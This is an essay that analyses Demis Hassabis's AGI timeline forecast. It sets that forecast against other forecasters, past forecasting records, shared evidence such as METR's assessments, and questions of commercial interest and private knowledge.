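The AI Futures Project expects faster progress than Hassabis does. It gives roughly even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This is the project's second milestone and is about as demanding as Hassabis's AGI, for which the earliest date in his range is October 2028. The project expects AI to take over AI research first and then quickly close the remaining gaps. Hassabis said in May that this kind of self-improvement had not begun, and nobody has reported him saying since then that his forecast depends on it.

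The definitions make the gap between Hassabis's forecast and the expert panel's harder to explain. A system could meet the panel's standard in physics by outperforming nine out of ten working physicists, which is far short of Einstein's level. Panellists who expected that in 2050 would presumably expect Hassabis's version of AGI later. The panel's requirements about price and commercial availability would make its date later too, but they seem unlikely to add twenty years, so most of the gap must come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

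The panel has already been wrong once about the speed of AI progress. It forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a person. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. AI had almost reached the year-end figure with more than seven months left.

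It is less clear how much Erdil disagrees with Hassabis. His "full automation" may include physical work, which needs robots and factories, and he gives about a 20% chance that AI more competent than any human expert, something like Hassabis's AGI, will arrive before 2029. If Hassabis thinks AGI is likely within two to three years, they disagree about speed. But he may have meant only that AGI "may" arrive by then, as most reports put it, in which case the two colleagues' views could be closer than the dates 2029 and 2040 make them look.

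### Commercial interest

Hassabis gains if people believe AGI is near, because he chairs a lab that sells AI and runs a company that raises money on its promise. After Brockman's briefing, Siegler argued that AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it that way. Readers could fairly suspect Google of doing the same.

In his defence, Hassabis has criticised rivals for loosening the definition of AGI and sounding too certain, perhaps to raise money. His October forecast was also weaker advertising than Brockman's, since he said AGI was at least two years away seven weeks after OpenAI had welcomed the world to the AGI era. His lab's main model was running late, which may have given him good reason to say that nobody had reached AGI yet, but that would not explain why he moved his date closer.

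Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, told Fortune (2025) that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to work at the companies developing them. By this account, the heads of AI labs would be too optimistic as a group even if they were sincere. Hassabis is an obvious example, since he founded a company to build AGI when few scientists took the idea seriously.

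Self-selection can explain why Hassabis's forecasts are shorter than those of academics. It is much worse at explaining why he shortened them, because he was the same sort of person, with the same career, when he said five to ten years. People without a stake in the companies also shortened their forecasts. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that AI leaders' statements might well be marketing hype, but that many researchers inside and outside the labs, including him, believed them.

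### A record of failed forecasts

程 compared the mood around AGI in October to the story of the boy who cried wolf, because people have heard so many announcements that they can hardly tell how far the technology has come. Bold AI predictions have a poor record. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among five high-profile forecasts that had come due. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The success was a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

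Five forecasts are a tiny sample, and the site deliberately collects the loudest ones, which are likely to be the rashest. Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, compared a broader set of forecasts, covering 18 months, with what happened, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and the heads of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic.

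Forecasters greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. In November 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. This happened in less than a year. Superforecasters had earlier given AI only a 2.3% chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal by 2025, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, a campaign about the dangers of superintelligence.

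Expert forecasts have not always been too slow, though. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked an older survey of AI researchers against events and found that six milestones came sooner than expected and six came later or had still not come. Even the AI 2027 scenario, which many people thought absurdly fast, was only somewhat too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%.

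Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months. The rule may not apply to Hassabis, because it comes from short-range predictions and he is more careful than most of those leaders. If it did, his October 2026 forecast of two to three years would become two to nine years, and AGI would arrive between October 2028 and October 2035. The later date is almost exactly where his December 2025 forecast ended.

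Past failures are a good reason to widen a range of only one year. They are much weaker evidence about whether AGI is close, because they don't account for the new evidence. Forecasters in earlier decades had no AI systems that wrote most of a program or settled open problems in mathematics. But each generation of forecasters has had something new to point to, and nearly all the successes Todd counts are in areas where a computer can check the answer. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting progress in continual learning or scientific invention.

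### Shared evidence

Agreement among forecasters in November 2026 is weaker evidence because many of them had read the same material. Lifland and colleagues called the METR assessment the biggest single reason for changing their forecasts. Patel cited it near the start of his essay and thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, for working on the essay with him. He then interviewed Kokotajlo and Christiano, and Mowshowitz wrote about all of them.

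Suppose each of five forecasters has a 30% chance of misjudging how much AI is speeding up research. The chance that all five are wrong is about 0.2% if they work from separate evidence, but 30% if they all rely on one report that has a 30% chance of being misleading. Several of the AI Futures Project's methods have this weakness because they extrapolate from figures about a single company, Anthropic.

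Mowshowitz asked impatiently why anyone had needed three people from METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace. One answer is that METR has much less to gain from the claim than the labs do, so the confirmation added some evidence, though it should be counted only once.

Hassabis's forecast is less exposed to this problem than the November ones, because it came out two weeks before METR's assessment. But it isn't independent either, because he follows the same model releases as everyone else, talks to the heads of the other labs, and could read what Anthropic published in September about Claude's share of its research. Together, his forecast and the later ones are stronger evidence than any one of them, but much weaker than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

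### Unreleased systems

Hassabis can see Google's models before the public does and knows which research projects are going well, which is a good reason to pay attention when he changes his mind. But nobody outside Google can tell whether he has seen something important. Kinniment and colleagues, for example, based METR's November capability update on publicly available models.

The argument that Hassabis has private knowledge comes from other people. In May he cited agents and tools that anyone could try, and in the quotations reported from October he mentions no secret system. He handed over the daily running of the lab in August, so by October he may have been further from its newest work than he had been in the spring.

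Erdil's forecast is a useful check on Hassabis's because they work for the same lab. Erdil expects full automation around 2040. As a researcher on one project, he may not see everything that Hassabis sees as chair of the whole company. Still, if Google had a system that made AGI by 2029 obvious to anyone who used it, it would be surprising for a colleague's median forecast to be 2040.

Outsiders can partly solve this problem when a company gives them access. Patel notes that METR's staff spent three months embedded at Anthropic. Readers could not see much of the evidence, but people with no product to sell had examined it. A similar assessment of Google DeepMind would test Hassabis's private evidence much better than another interview with him.
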